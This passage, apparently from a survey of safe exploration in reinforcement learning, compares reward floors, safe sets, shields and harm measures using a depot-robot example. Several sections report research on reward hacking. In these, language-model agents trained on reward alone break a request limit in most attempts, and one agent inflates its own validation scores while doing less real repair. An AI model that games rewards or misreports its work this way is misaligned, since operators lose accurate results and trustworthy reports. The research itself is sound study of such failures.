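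In their main experiments, Murali and colleagues used L = 0.08, λ = 1 and a noise scale of 0.04. For a grid of 400 states with δ = 0.05, their formula gives a margin of 0.33 after one nearby reading, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred, and the margin never falls below 0.08. The margin also limits their reward guarantee, because the proof allows a gap of 2β̄ / (1 − γ) to the best safe policy, where β̄ is the margin at which exploration ends. With γ = 0.99, the allowed gap is more than 16, in a problem where a steady reward of 1 per step is worth 100.

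The practical results are much better than this bound. On a 40-by-40 grid of Martian terrain with one-sixth of the squares unsafe, CoLSAFE-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 seconds for SNO-MDP with early stopping. It also certified nearly three times as many states, though this ratio may be unreliable because the paper reports 1,979 certified states for CoLSAFE-MDP on a grid of 1,600 squares. CoLSAFE-MDP ended with a mean reward of 0.98, compared with 0.57 for SNO-MDP, and made no unsafe moves while expanding the safe set, where SNO-MDP made one. On synthetic grids, CoLSAFE-MDP needed more rounds than SNO-MDP to expand the safe set, but it finished sooner because each round was much quicker.

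### Known limits, unknown effects of actions

The depot robot that knows where the staff-only area is, but not how far it slides, needs a different method because it has no safety values to measure and lacks the model of the environment that a shield depends on. Thomas, Luo and Ma's agent learned such a model during training and committed violations while the model was still poor. To avoid these violations, the agent must start with a rough model and take only actions that are safe under every version of the environment it cannot yet rule out.

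Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, ask how far such an agent can safely explore. They assume that each action in each state has one true outcome, which the agent does not know. The agent's uncertain model lists the possible next states for each action in each state, and the list always includes the true one. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs in which every state is permitted and every possible outcome is a state where the agent has an action in the zone. The backward calculation for a shield produces the largest feasible zone if it assumes that the worst outcome on the list always occurs.

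Their algorithm, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), alternates between two steps.

1. It calculates the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. The agent tries every action in that zone, which replaces each list of possible outcomes there with the true one. The algorithm then uses these results to shorten the lists outside the zone.

The second step relies on a limit, again called L, on how much the outcome can change when the state or action changes by one unit. Suppose the robot is 4 metres from the staff-only area. It has learned that a push of strength 1 moves it 2 metres. Under its rough model, a push of strength 2 might move it up to 6 metres. If L = 1.5, the stronger push can move it at most 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 metres. The robot can rule out every longer distance and try the push, as long as it can stop at each remaining distance.

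Yang, Zheng and Li prove that some assumption of this kind is necessary, because the zone can grow only if the model improves outside it, and all the data come from inside. With a suitable L, the zone never shrinks, the model's uncertainty never increases, and in a finite environment the zone and the model stop changing after a limited number of rounds. Yang, Zheng and Li call this end point the equilibrium of safe exploration, where the agent can't safely learn anything more without new assumptions.

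The feasible zone at equilibrium may be much smaller than the true one. Yang, Zheng and Li tested SEE on three simulated tasks with small grids of states, and it never violated a constraint.

| Task | Rounds | Share of the true feasible zone found |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a moving point within limits on position and speed | 8 | 100% |
| Keep a pendulum within limits on angle and speed | 14 | 52% |
| Steer a unicycle around an obstacle | 10 | 95.8% |

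Part of the shortfall on the pendulum may occur because the algorithm compares outcomes in pairs and so misses some that the agent could rule out. It compares them in pairs because finding every such outcome is NP-hard.

The results depend heavily on L. For the moving point, the true value is 1.73. SEE still found the whole zone with an estimate of 1.90, but only 1% of it with an estimate of 2.00. The depot example shows how this can happen. With L = 2.5, the stronger push might move the robot 4.5 metres, so the robot could not try it or learn anything from it. The results depend just as much on what the agent knows at the start. When it knew the true effects of its actions in a slightly smaller region around its starting point, SEE found only 0.4% of the moving point's zone, down from 100%.

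An estimate of L that is too low is worse, because the agent may rule out the true outcome and enter an unsafe state. Yang, Zheng and Li suggest starting with a high estimate and lowering it until exploration succeeds, without going below the true value. But the operators don't know the true value, and successful exploration doesn't show that the estimate is still above it. Statistical methods can estimate L from recorded data, but the data must be representative of the states the agent has not seen.

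The true feasible zone may also have several separate parts. As with the line of cells, an agent that starts in one part will probably stay there, and someone would have to restart it in another. SEE assumes that the agent can begin a run in any state, which is easy in a simulator, but a person would have to carry a physical robot to its starting state.

### Exploring with an accepted risk

If actions have random outcomes, there may be no state from which the agent is certain to stay safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications* (Huh and Yang, 2020) lets operators accept a probability α of entering an unsafe state during a run. The agent is given the list of unsafe states but no model of the environment. It starts with a baseline policy, and its first safe set contains the states from which that policy has a risk of at most α. Each later policy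 must keep the risk within α from every state in the current safe set, so the set can grow but never shrink.

The agent explores by using whatever part of the allowed risk α its present policy leaves unused. Suppose α is 10%, the present policy has a risk of 2% from every state in the safe set, and a run lasts eight steps on average. The unused 8% allows an extra 1% of risk per step. Huh and Yang give an example with five cells in a row. The agent knows how to stay safe in the three cells on the left and treats the fourth, which it has never visited, as certain to be unsafe. From the third cell it usually turns back, but with a small probability it steps into the fourth. If it gets back safely often enough, it adds the fourth cell to the safe set.

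The depot robot explored this way under an episode floor, when a 10% cap on runs along route D limited its loss of reward. Here the cap limits how often the agent enters a forbidden state, so the method suits violations that people can fix afterwards. The guarantee also assumes that the agent's risk estimates are exact, although the agent has to learn them as it explores.

### Testing each policy on many possible environments

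SEE has to go through every state and action, which is impossible for a robot with dozens of continuous measurements. Vignola and colleagues avoid this by checking a whole policy against a sample of possible environments. The agent draws several models at random from a Gaussian process, each a different guess at what every action does. After each episode, it adjusts the models to keep them within the range the data still allow. It then looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that keep the predicted cost slightly below the limit in every model.

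The policy must also lead the agent through situations whose outcomes are uncertain enough to be informative. Earlier methods, including that of Wendl and colleagues, encouraged this by adding a bonus to the reward, but the size of the bonus needed careful tuning. A minimum requirement on uncertainty has no effect when the most rewarding policy is already informative enough. When no policy can meet the requirement, the agent has learned enough, so it drops the requirement and keeps the best policy it can find.

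If the sample is large enough, at least one of the models is probably very close to the real environment. A policy that is safe in all of them is then safe in that one, and the slightly lower limit covers the remaining difference. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. Exploration also ends after a limited number of episodes, with a policy close to the best the agent could have reached through gradual, safe changes. This comparison leaves out safe policies that such changes can't reach. For example, if a car can't stop or turn round, any series of small changes from passing an obstacle on the left to passing it on the right would include a policy that hits the obstacle.

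The number of models that the theory requires grows very quickly. If B limits how far the real environment may differ from the initial model, k is the number of quantities that describe the state, and φ is a term that rises as the required closeness becomes stricter, the number is

log δ / log(1 − exp(−k(B²/2 + φ)))

With invented values of k = 2, B = 2, φ = 3 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 66,000 models. Vignola and colleagues used 30. With that many, their agent kept the cost within the limit throughout training and earned nearly the best possible reward on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. An agent that checked only the average model broke the limit on both tasks. The main experiments also drew the models by a faster method, which the proof does not cover.

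They then tried the method on a remote-controlled racing car that had to reach a goal behind a stack of tyres. They replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks, which have no guarantee, and pretrained them on recordings of real driving. In three training runs, the car improved on its initial policy and stayed within the cost limit. A version that used only the average prediction had higher costs from collisions.

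As in any constrained Markov decision process, the limit applies to an average, so it does not prevent the agent from entering a particular forbidden state. Keeping a complex robot within its limits in every state while it learns is a harder problem, which Vignola and colleagues leave to future work.

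## What does each definition let the same agent do?

Moldovan and Abbeel treat every definition of safe exploration as a restriction on the policies an agent may use. We can therefore compare the definitions by checking which of the depot robot's four routes each one allows. Both floors in the table use α = 0.1, and the last rule allows a 1% chance of entering the staff-only area on each run.

| Rule | A (baseline, pays 10) | B (pays 14, always crosses) | C (averages 11.88, crosses on 1% of runs) | D (pays 0 to 15, permitted areas only) |
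|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running-total floor | Always | Always | Always | Once for every nine runs of A |
| Per-episode floor | Always | Always | Always | At random, on up to 10% of runs |
| Strict safe set | Always | Never | Never | Always |
| Safe set with 1% tolerance | Always | At random, on up to 1% of runs | Always | Always |

The limits on D apply if the robot takes route A whenever it doesn't take D, and if it must allow for D giving no reward. They loosen as the robot learns how much reward D gives.

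Either reward floor lets the robot cross the staff-only area on every run. Under a running total, B builds up the budget five times as fast as A. The strict safe set permanently rules out B and C but allows D from the first run, regardless of D's reward.

The reward floors limit how often the robot can take route D because its reward is unknown. Suppose a fifth route always gave a reward of 12 but passed through a wing missing from the floor plan. The floors would allow that route at once because its reward is known. A strict safe set doesn't restrict routes for having unknown rewards, but it would keep the robot off this one until someone had checked the wing.

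### What a small tolerance adds up to

Operators usually have to accept some risk, but a tolerance of 1% per run is larger than it looks. The chance that 100 runs of route C include at least one crossing is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Over 1,000 runs, the robot would cross about ten times on average. Operators who wanted a 1% risk across all 1,000 runs would have to set the tolerance at about 0.001% per run, which would exclude C.

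A tolerance set on the average number of steps per run in the staff-only area is stricter than the same tolerance set on the chance of entering it. If the average is at most 0.01, the chance of a crossing is at most 1%, because every run with a crossing contributes at least one step. But if the chance of a crossing is 1% and each crossing on route C lasts five steps, the average is 0.05, which is above the 0.01 limit. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves more generally that a suitable limit on average cost implies a limit on the probability of a violation, but that the two are not equivalent.

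*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version that some researchers use instead, which requires the total cost of a run to stay within a limit with probability 1. If the limit is zero, this is a strict safe set. A limit of five steps would let the robot take route B every time, as long as each crossing stayed within that limit.

### Why neither definition implies the other

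The reward floor permits every policy π whose value V(π) is at least F, while the safe-set definition permits every policy whose chance of leaving the safe set is at most ε. Always taking route B meets the floor but exceeds the tolerance ε. If route D's reward is less than 9, always taking it stays within the tolerance but falls below the floor, so neither definition permits every policy that the other does.

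The two collections would be identical only if both of these conditions held:

- every policy that breaks the specification earns less than F
- every policy that obeys the specification earns at least F

The condition on obedient policies can hold in practice. For example, if the operators knew that D gave a reward of at least 9, the robot could fall below the reward floor only by leaving the permitted areas.

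The condition on disobedient policies is much harder to satisfy, because an agent can choose at random. If a forbidden route pays nothing, a robot that takes it on 10% of runs and route A on the rest still averages 9. Whenever the floor is below the baseline's value, some such mixture will meet it, so the floor cannot guarantee a strict safe set unless the agent has no way of leaving that set.

Even with α = 0, if some permitted route earns more reward than A, the robot can combine it with a small share of forbidden runs and still average 10. A reward floor can therefore guarantee a strict safe set only if the baseline is already the best policy, and then the agent has no reason to explore.

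Operators might accept a weaker condition and hope that, above the reward floor, earning more never makes the agent less safe. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that this is rarely true. The paper calls two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the total reward under one and lowers it under the other. We can treat safety as a reward function by penalizing the agent for each step in a forbidden state.

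One of their results covers the set of all policies whose reward is within a fixed distance of the best possible. A reward floor defines such a set. If B is the best route, for example, a floor of 9 admits every policy within 5 of the best. Two reward functions conflict on this set unless one of them is constant there or both rank all the policies in the same order. Reward and safety already conflict over routes A and B, since B's reward is 4 higher but B is less safe.

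The theorem does not show how often an agent will find such a conflict or how much harm would follow, and Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. The theorem also depends on the agent being free to randomise. For a finite list of policies, they prove that pairs of reward functions without any conflict exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a gap in that proof and extends the theory to agents that plan with an inaccurate model of the environment. Such a model is essentially bound to rank some worse policy above a better one when the set of policies is large, even if the reward is right.

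### How a reward floor permits harm

Route B passes because its reward does not record the harm. Shen (2026) produced the same situation with language-model agents in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*. In one task, an agent completes computing jobs and may send requests to an outside service up to a stated limit. The reward accurately measures completed work. The agent can do an acceptable job within the limit, but it gets more work done by exceeding it.

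| Agent | Work completed (maximum 1) | Attempts that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.675 | 27.1% |
| Trained on reward alone | 0.908 | 75.0% |
| Trained on reward minus a penalty for violations | 0.689 | 8.3% |

If the operators used the untrained agent as the baseline, a floor with α = 0.1 would be about 0.61. All three agents would pass, and the one that broke the rules most often would pass by the widest margin.

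In another of Shen's tasks, the agent had to repair software and was scored on its own validation reports. Training brought the reported score close to its maximum while the agent did less actual repair. A floor on that score would not even have preserved the repair work the operators wanted.

Route C passes because the floor applies to its average return. A route that returned 12 on good runs and 0 on bad ones would meet a floor of 9 even if a quarter of its runs were bad. If it returned 18 on good runs, half could be bad. The higher the return on good runs, the more bad runs an agent can have and still meet the floor.

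With a running total, the agent can also use surplus reward from past runs to offset later losses, even if that reward came from harmful behaviour. Twenty runs of route B build up a surplus of 100, enough to cover eleven runs in a row with no reward.

A reward floor also doesn't prevent any harm the baseline already does. If route A crossed the staff-only area, the floor would still be 9, and the robot would return to A every time its budget ran low. A strict safe set would stop the robot on the first run.

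The running-total condition does count permanent damage that reduces the agent's reward, because the total has to stay above the floor at every later step. Suppose a run of D might wreck the robot so that it never earned reward again. A budget of 900 would cover that run and the next 99, and then the total would fall below the floor. To try D safely, a robot with a working life of 1,000 runs would first have to make 900 runs of A. An agent that applied the condition correctly would hardly ever risk permanent damage to its own reward.

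The assumptions behind the available algorithms exclude this problem. Garcelon and colleagues assume for CUCRL2 that the environment is ergodic, so no mistake is permanent, and their episodic version relies on a reset before each episode. If the environment is not ergodic, an agent running CUCRL2 may try D after nine runs of A, and the proof does not apply. Permanent damage that does not reduce reward, such as an injury to a staff member, would not count against the floor in any case.

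### Would a stricter floor help?

Lowering α would not rule out routes B and C. Both earn more reward than A, so they pass even at α = 0, the strictest floor, which lets the robot lose nothing against the baseline. At that setting, A no longer adds to the budget, and a run of D might reduce it by 10. The robot could then try D only after three runs of B or six runs of C, so it would have to cross the staff-only area before it could experiment.

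Applying the floor to every episode stops the agent from using a surplus in some episodes to offset a shortfall in others. It still allows B and C, whose average rewards are above the floor in every episode. A floor on the reward actually received in each run would rule out C, which yields no reward in one run in 100, but would still allow B, which always yields 14. It would also rule out D, and no agent can be sure of meeting it when rewards are random.

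The floor still permits B when the baseline is the harmless route A, because the agent only has to match the baseline's reward. Baseline bootstrapping, the method of Laroche and colleagues, instead makes the new policy copy the baseline's actions wherever data is scarce. If the robot had only ever taken A, that rule would keep it off B, but also off D.

The most serious reply is that the operators should put the harm into the reward. Suppose they subtract a penalty for each crossing. B falls below the floor once the penalty exceeds 5. For C the penalty must exceed 288, because it applies on only one run in 100:

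11.88 − 0.01 × 288 = 9

A penalty can also be large enough to change what the agent prefers but too small to affect what the floor permits. With a penalty of 4.5, B is worth 9.5. A robot that maximised reward would prefer A to B, but the floor would never forbid B. Shen says that, in general, changing the preference requires a penalty larger than the gap between the best policy that breaks the rules and the best one that obeys them. The operators would need to know this gap before the agent had explored.

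Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2021) object to penalties on similar grounds in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*. They think it is fundamentally difficult to tune a reward so that it correctly trades off a pedestrian's life against battery efficiency. A well-chosen penalty can close the gap that route B exposes, but to choose one, the operators must decide which harms matter and how much. An intent specification already requires them to decide which harms matter.

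### Counting the people who end up worse off

Another way to repair the floor is to keep the comparison with a baseline but apply it to individuals. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define harm as an outcome worse than the same person would have had under a reference action. For people in state x, the harm rate of action a relative to reference action a′ is

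HR(x; a, a′) = Pr(Y(a) < Y(a′) | x)

where Y(a) is the outcome a person would have after action a.

In one example, four patients each receive either surgery or medication on two occasions. Giving everyone surgery both times produces the highest total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases the patient would have done better with medication. Giving everyone surgery on the first occasion and medication on the second lowers the total by about 3%, to 29, and reduces the harm rate from half to a quarter.

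An agent can either maximise the outcome minus β times the harm rate, where a larger β means more caution, or maximise the outcome while keeping the total harm rate below a limit. Li, Wu and Shi show that both versions lead to the same policy if the operators choose matching values for β and the limit.

The difficulty is that nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. A patient who has surgery does not also have medication under the same conditions. Li, Wu and Shi therefore assume a value for ρ, the correlation between the two outcomes. With normally distributed outcomes, the harm rate is

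Φ((r′ − r) / σ), where σ² = s² + s′² − 2ρss′

Here r and s are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome under action a, r′ and s′ are those under the reference, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Suppose the treatment's mean is 1 point higher than the reference's, and both standard deviations are 1. The harm rate is 24% if ρ = 0, 16% if ρ = 0.5 and about 1% if ρ = 0.9. All three values fit the data equally well, so operators who set a 5% limit on the harm rate could not tell from the data whether the treatment met it. Li, Wu and Shi recommend trying a range of values for ρ.

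The experiment tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four possible drug combinations, one of which served as the reference. These are the results for ρ = 0.

| Policy | Average outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Historical treatment | 3.345 | 38.3% |
| Random choice | 3.360 | 33.9% |
| Trained on outcome alone | 6.063 | 26.8% |
| Trained with β = 3 | 5.324 | 12.2% |
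| Trained with β = 7 | 5.095 | 6.5% |

A reward floor at 90% of the historical outcome would be 3.01, and every policy in the table would pass, including random choice. The harm rate differs among policies that all pass this floor. With β = 3, the harm rate fell by more than half, while the average outcome fell by 12%.

The results changed little when Li, Wu and Shi varied ρ. With β = 3, the harm rate stayed between 12.2% and 13.0%. But the reported rates for the other policies did not change, although they should have under the formula. Li, Wu and Shi seem to have varied ρ only in training, not in the final measurement, so the test is little help in judging how uncertain the harm rates are.

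For the depot robot, with reward as the outcome and route A as the reference, the harm rate is 1% for route C and zero for route B, because B earns more reward than A every time. Counterfactual harm therefore captures harm that an average would hide, but not harm that the outcome doesn't measure. It also compares only immediate outcomes, so on its own it would miss the later damage from a treatment that helps this month.

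The harm rate also depends on the reference used. Li, Wu and Shi also define harm relative to a baseline policy, comparing each action with the one the baseline would have chosen. If the historical treatment were the baseline, its harm rate would be zero, because each action would be compared with itself. Its rate in the table is 38.3% because they compared it with a fixed drug combination instead.

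### What a safe set permits

A safe set has the opposite weakness, because it lets an agent perform ruinously badly as long as it stays in permitted states. If D gives no reward, the robot earns 10,000 less over 1,000 runs than it would have on route A. A running-total floor with α = 0.1 would have limited the loss to 1,000. In the chemical plant that Moldovan and Abbeel describe, an agent could keep every valve within its permitted range while revenue fell too low to cover expenses.

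Sometimes poor performance is itself the harm. Suppose an intent specification for the HIV patients lists all four drug combinations as acceptable. An agent that picks one at random each month never leaves the safe set, but its patients have an average outcome of 3.360, when a trained policy could achieve 6.063.

The safe set places no limit on how much reward the agent loses while it is learning. An agent that also maximises reward with a good learning algorithm will abandon a bad option, but only once it has learned enough. The methods that Wachi and Sui compared on Martian terrain were all safe, yet the worst earned less than half as much reward as the best.

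*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) defends holding safety to a stricter standard than reward. It accepts approximately optimal policies but requires verified safety, because rewards naturally capture matters such as reaching a destination quickly, while the constraints concern traffic accidents that could kill someone. This argument is convincing for a car, where arriving late is a minor loss, but much less so for medical treatment, where the reward measures the patient's health.

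### Testing agents where reward and safety conflict

Hunt and colleagues call an environment reward-aligned if its highest-reward policy is also safe, and reward-misaligned otherwise. Reward alignment is weaker than agreement between the two definitions, because it concerns only the best policy, and an agent follows many worse ones while it learns.

VSRL (Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning) has been tested in both kinds of environment. The agent sees only images. An object detector, trained beforehand on one picture of each dangerous object and one background, finds the objects that matter for safety. A shield derived from a computer-checked proof then tests each proposed action and replaces an unsafe one with a safe action chosen at random. The specification covers only the dangerous objects, so the detector doesn't need to recognise objects that affect only the reward. The safety proof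 assumes that the detector's errors stay below a known bound.

The four tasks were as follows:

- **Collecting symbols:** the agent gains a point for each X and loses one for each O.
- **Cruise control:** a car must follow another without hitting it or falling too far behind.
- **Reaching a goal:** the agent must avoid obstacles, and hitting one ends the episode.
- **Cleaning up:** the agent earns reward for picking up messes. If it hits an obstacle, the obstacle disappears and a random number of new messes appear in its place.

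The cleaning task is the one with a misaligned reward, because an agent can increase its reward by hitting obstacles and cleaning up afterwards. The 2020 version of the paper compares VSRL with unshielded PPO, a standard learning algorithm.

| Task | Reward, PPO | Reward, VSRL | Unsafe actions in training, PPO | Unsafe actions in training, VSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting symbols | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
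| Cruise control | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Reaching a goal | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
| Cleaning up | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

When collecting symbols, the two agents earned the same reward, although one took 7,500 unsafe actions in training and the other took none, so reward was a poor measure of safety. On the goal task, PPO would meet a reward floor set at 90% of VSRL's reward. The cruise-control results show that a shield can also improve reward. They confirm that alignment does not make exploration safe, because PPO took more unsafe actions there than on any other task.

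The cleaning task is weaker evidence than its design suggests. If PPO had learned to exploit the obstacles, it should have earned more reward than VSRL, but it earned slightly less, and Hunt and colleagues report that both agents struggled to learn the task. They attribute this difficulty to episodes ending when the agent hits an obstacle, but by their own description that does not happen in the cleaning task. The experiment shows that the shield worked in a misaligned environment, but not how much reward an agent gives up by staying safe when breaking the rules earns more.

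Percentage floors also don't work with these negative rewards. If PPO is the baseline, its reward is −0.25 and a 90% floor is −0.225, so the baseline itself falls below the floor. Garcelon and colleagues avoid this by assuming that rewards are never negative.

Later work has removed some of VSRL's assumptions. VSRL needs an accurate model of how the dangerous objects move, and Hunt and colleagues left learning such a model to future research. In *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), the agent learns its model while it explores, using optimistic estimates of what unfamiliar actions might achieve and pessimistic estimates of whether they are safe. Under regularity assumptions, it stays safe throughout learning and finds a near-optimal policy in finite time. A practical version can learn from images. VELM, a method by Wang and Zhu described in *Learning to Undo* (2025), learns a model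 made of explicit formulas, so software can verify which regions are safe. This may not work in large or highly random environments, where suitable formulas are hard to find.

Shen's experiments include the conflict between reward and rules that the cleaning task lacked. For every task, software checks that an agent can reach an acceptable result within the rules and that some violation earns more reward than any permitted strategy. Even when only a quarter of the training tasks contained a conflict, 97.9% of attempts on the computing task ended in a profitable violation after 128 rounds of training.

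In the computing task from the same experiments, the agent trained with a penalty for breaking the rules completed 0.689 of the work. This was 24% less than the agent trained on reward alone, but slightly more than the untrained agent. When the operators raised the allowance, the penalized agent used the extra requests within the rules in 93.8% of attempts and completed 0.965 of the work. It would therefore have met a reward floor based on the untrained agent under both allowances, but it would not have stayed within a strict safe set, because it broke the rules in 8.3% of attempts under the lower allowance. The penalty discouraged violations but, unlike VSRL's shield, did not block any actions.

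## What if the safe states are described wrongly or incompletely?

VSRL's shield blocked every action that was unsafe under its specification, but it could not protect anyone from dangers missing from that specification. The depot's operators want a robot that hurts nobody and breaks nothing, but a shield would enforce only the list of permitted areas they have written.

Operators may forget a hazard. If they list the loading bay as safe but overlook its unguarded edge, the shield will let the robot drive over that edge.

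A state description may be unable to express a hazard. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, uses an example from the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments that Leike and colleagues published in 2017. A box stands between the agent and its goal. Pushing the box from the north traps it permanently in a corner, while pushing it from the west leaves it where the agent can still move it. The agent enters the same cell in both cases, so a list of permitted cells cannot distinguish them, but a state description that also included the box's position could.

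A ban can also be so broad that it makes the task impossible. If the robot may never come within two metres of a person, and people always stand at the packing tables, it can't deliver parcels there. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, measured a milder case in simulation, where a robot had to push a box to a target while limiting its collisions. Lowering the limit on average collisions per run from 35 to 20 cut a standard algorithm's reward from 4.77 to 1.81.

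Operators will usually notice if the specification bans too much, because the robot stops doing its job, but they may not notice that it omits a hazard until someone gets hurt.

### Getting home with a stated probability

Moldovan and Abbeel argued in 2012 that an operator who knows every hazard may still be unable to write a correct list of safe states. They therefore defined safety for whole policies.

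Their definition uses a home state, s₀, and a recall time, T, when the operators end the run, perhaps because a helicopter is low on fuel. The agent explores with an outbound policy until T and then switches to a return policy. The outbound policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

E[Pr(the agent gets from S_T to s₀)] ≥ δ

S_T is the agent's state at the recall time, and δ is the required chance of success, so a value near 1 is strict. E averages over random outcomes, the uncertain recall time and every version of the environment that the agent still considers possible. Moldovan and Abbeel assume the run has a fixed probability 1 − γ of ending at each step. With γ = 0.99, it lasts about 100 steps on average.

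The same return policy has to work in every possible environment. Suppose a room has two exits. One leads home and the other locks behind the robot, but the robot doesn't know which is which. A way home certainly exists, but the robot has only a 50% chance of choosing it.

Planning with the average environment would also be a mistake. Suppose a door on the robot's way home is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. In the average environment, the door opens on half of all attempts, so ten attempts would almost certainly succeed. In reality, the chance of getting through is 50% no matter how many times the robot tries.

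### The same action in a safe and an unsafe policy

Moldovan and Abbeel's counterexample to safe sets is a small environment with a dead end. They compare two policies that take the same action in the starting state and pass through the same later state, B. One policy is safe at a level of 0.8, while the other is certain to finish in the dead end. Neither state B nor the shared action is safe or unsafe in itself, because the outcome depends on how often the agent visits each state.

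The depot could have a similar problem. Suppose the robot has a 2% chance of sliding into a pit each time it uses a certain ramp, and the operators require an 80% chance of getting it back.

| Uses of the ramp | Chance that the robot can still get home |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 11 | 80% |
| 100 | 13% |

A list of safe states either permits the ramp or bans it, so it cannot allow the robot to use the ramp once but not 100 times.

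The argument depends on the operators tolerating some risk. If they required certainty and knew how the environment worked, they could ban the ramp, and a list of permitted states and actions would be enough. Probabilistic shields have the same difficulty, because limiting the risk of each decision still lets the total risk build up over a run.

The return-based definition is also incomplete, because it covers only harm that stops the agent from getting home. A robot that crosses the staff-only area and then drives back satisfies the definition even at δ = 1.

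### An approximation that errs towards caution

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by turning 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a maze. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "X or Y or not Z". In the maze, the way home has one stage per clause, with three gates at each stage. A gate opens only if its part of the clause is true, and the agent does not know which variables are true. The agent has some chance of getting home exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so an efficient test for safe policies would also solve 3SAT efficiently.

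Their practical method plans with the average environment but makes a deduction for uncertainty. If P is the true but unknown probability of a transition and p is the agent's average estimate of it, the correction for taking action a in state s is

u(s, a) = Σ E[min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a))], summed over next states s′

The correction is zero when the agent knows what the action does and negative otherwise. For a door that is always open with probability q and otherwise always locked, it equals −2q(1 − q). With q = 0.9, that is −0.18. If v is the estimated chance of getting home through the door, then

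v = −0.18 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × v, so v = 0.8

The true chance of getting home is 0.9, but the method estimates the risk of failure at 20% instead of 10%. It never overstates the chance of getting home.

The agent plans in two steps:

1. It finds the return policy with the highest corrected chance of getting home from each state. This is an ordinary Markov decision process.
2. It finds the most informative outbound policy for which the average of those chances at the recall time, after further deductions for uncertainty on the way out, is at least δ. This is a constrained Markov decision process.

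The agent can solve both steps efficiently, and it repeats them after every move because each observation changes its beliefs. The drawback is that it may reject some safe policies.

Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover on a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45° but could only climb slopes of up to 5°. The scores measure how much uncertainty about the terrain fell.

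| Required chance of return, δ | Information gained |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that planned using the average environment without the correction did just as badly, even with δ = 0.98. At that setting, the corrected method took about 5.9 seconds to plan each move, and the unconstrained method took 1.6 seconds.

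### Can a longer memory repair the safe set?

A defender of safe sets could reply that the ramp is a problem only because the robot's state leaves out its past. If the state included a count of ramp uses, the eleventh and twelfth uses would start from different states, and the safe set could contain one without the other. The monitors that Goodall and colleagues use for rules about sequences already work this way.

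This repair keeps the robot safe but doesn't reproduce the original definition. Suppose the robot tosses a coin at the start and then uses the ramp either 20 times or not at all. Its chance of getting home is 67% in the first case and 100% in the second, an average of 83%, so the policy is safe at δ = 0.8. With the count, the robot would have to stop after eleven uses. Even if the robot remembered its full history, whether the twelfth use is acceptable would depend on what the policy would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

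The repair also increases the number of states. With 1,000 positions and a count from 0 to 11, the robot has 12,000 states. A second ramp with its own count brings this to 144,000. If the state had to record every past action, a robot choosing among four actions at each step would have about a trillion possible histories after 20 steps.

The state would also have to include what the agent knows. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's grids, the agent rejected a move as unsafe, then accepted it after seeing more of the map. The operators can set the count at eleven only if they know the risk per use is 2%. If it were 5%, the robot would have a 57% chance of getting home after eleven uses.

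Software can learn which parts of the past matter. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, use recorded runs with a single label each, safe or unsafe. A neural network condenses the history of a run into a short list of numbers, which becomes part of the agent's state. For each step it also estimates a score between 0 and 1, and

Pr(the run is safe) = p₀ × p₁ × p₂ × …

A step scores 1 if it adds no danger and low if it probably made the run unsafe. Later steps can't raise the product of these scores, so the method assumes that an agent can't undo a violation.

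They tested this on 12 simulated control tasks in which a run became unsafe once its total cost passed 25, a limit the agent was not given. The final policies kept the average cost below 25 on all 12 tasks. On one task, a four-legged walker earned a reward of 2,885, compared with 3,313 for an agent that was given the costs and the limit. Operators also lose the ability to check the description of what is safe, because it is stored as numbers inside a neural network instead of a list of areas. The method also needs examples of unsafe runs, and in these tests all the labels came from a script that had access to the true limit.

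### Asking people about imagined behaviour

People who cannot write a correct specification may still recognise danger when they see it. But learning from their judgements is a poor way to explore safely if the agent has to enter a dangerous state before anyone can label it.

*Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes ReQueST, a four-step DeepMind method in which people evaluate imagined behaviour instead.

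1. The software learns a model of how the environment responds to actions, using records of random movement or safe demonstrations.
2. It uses this model to generate imagined runs. Some have high predicted reward, to expose mistakes that an agent might exploit, and some have low predicted reward, to bring up possible dangers. Others are unlike anything so far, or are runs on which several copies of the reward predictor disagree.
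3. A person labels the steps of each run as good, neutral or unsafe, and the reward predictor learns from the labels.
4. Once the person is satisfied with the predictions, the agent starts work and uses both models to plan its actions.

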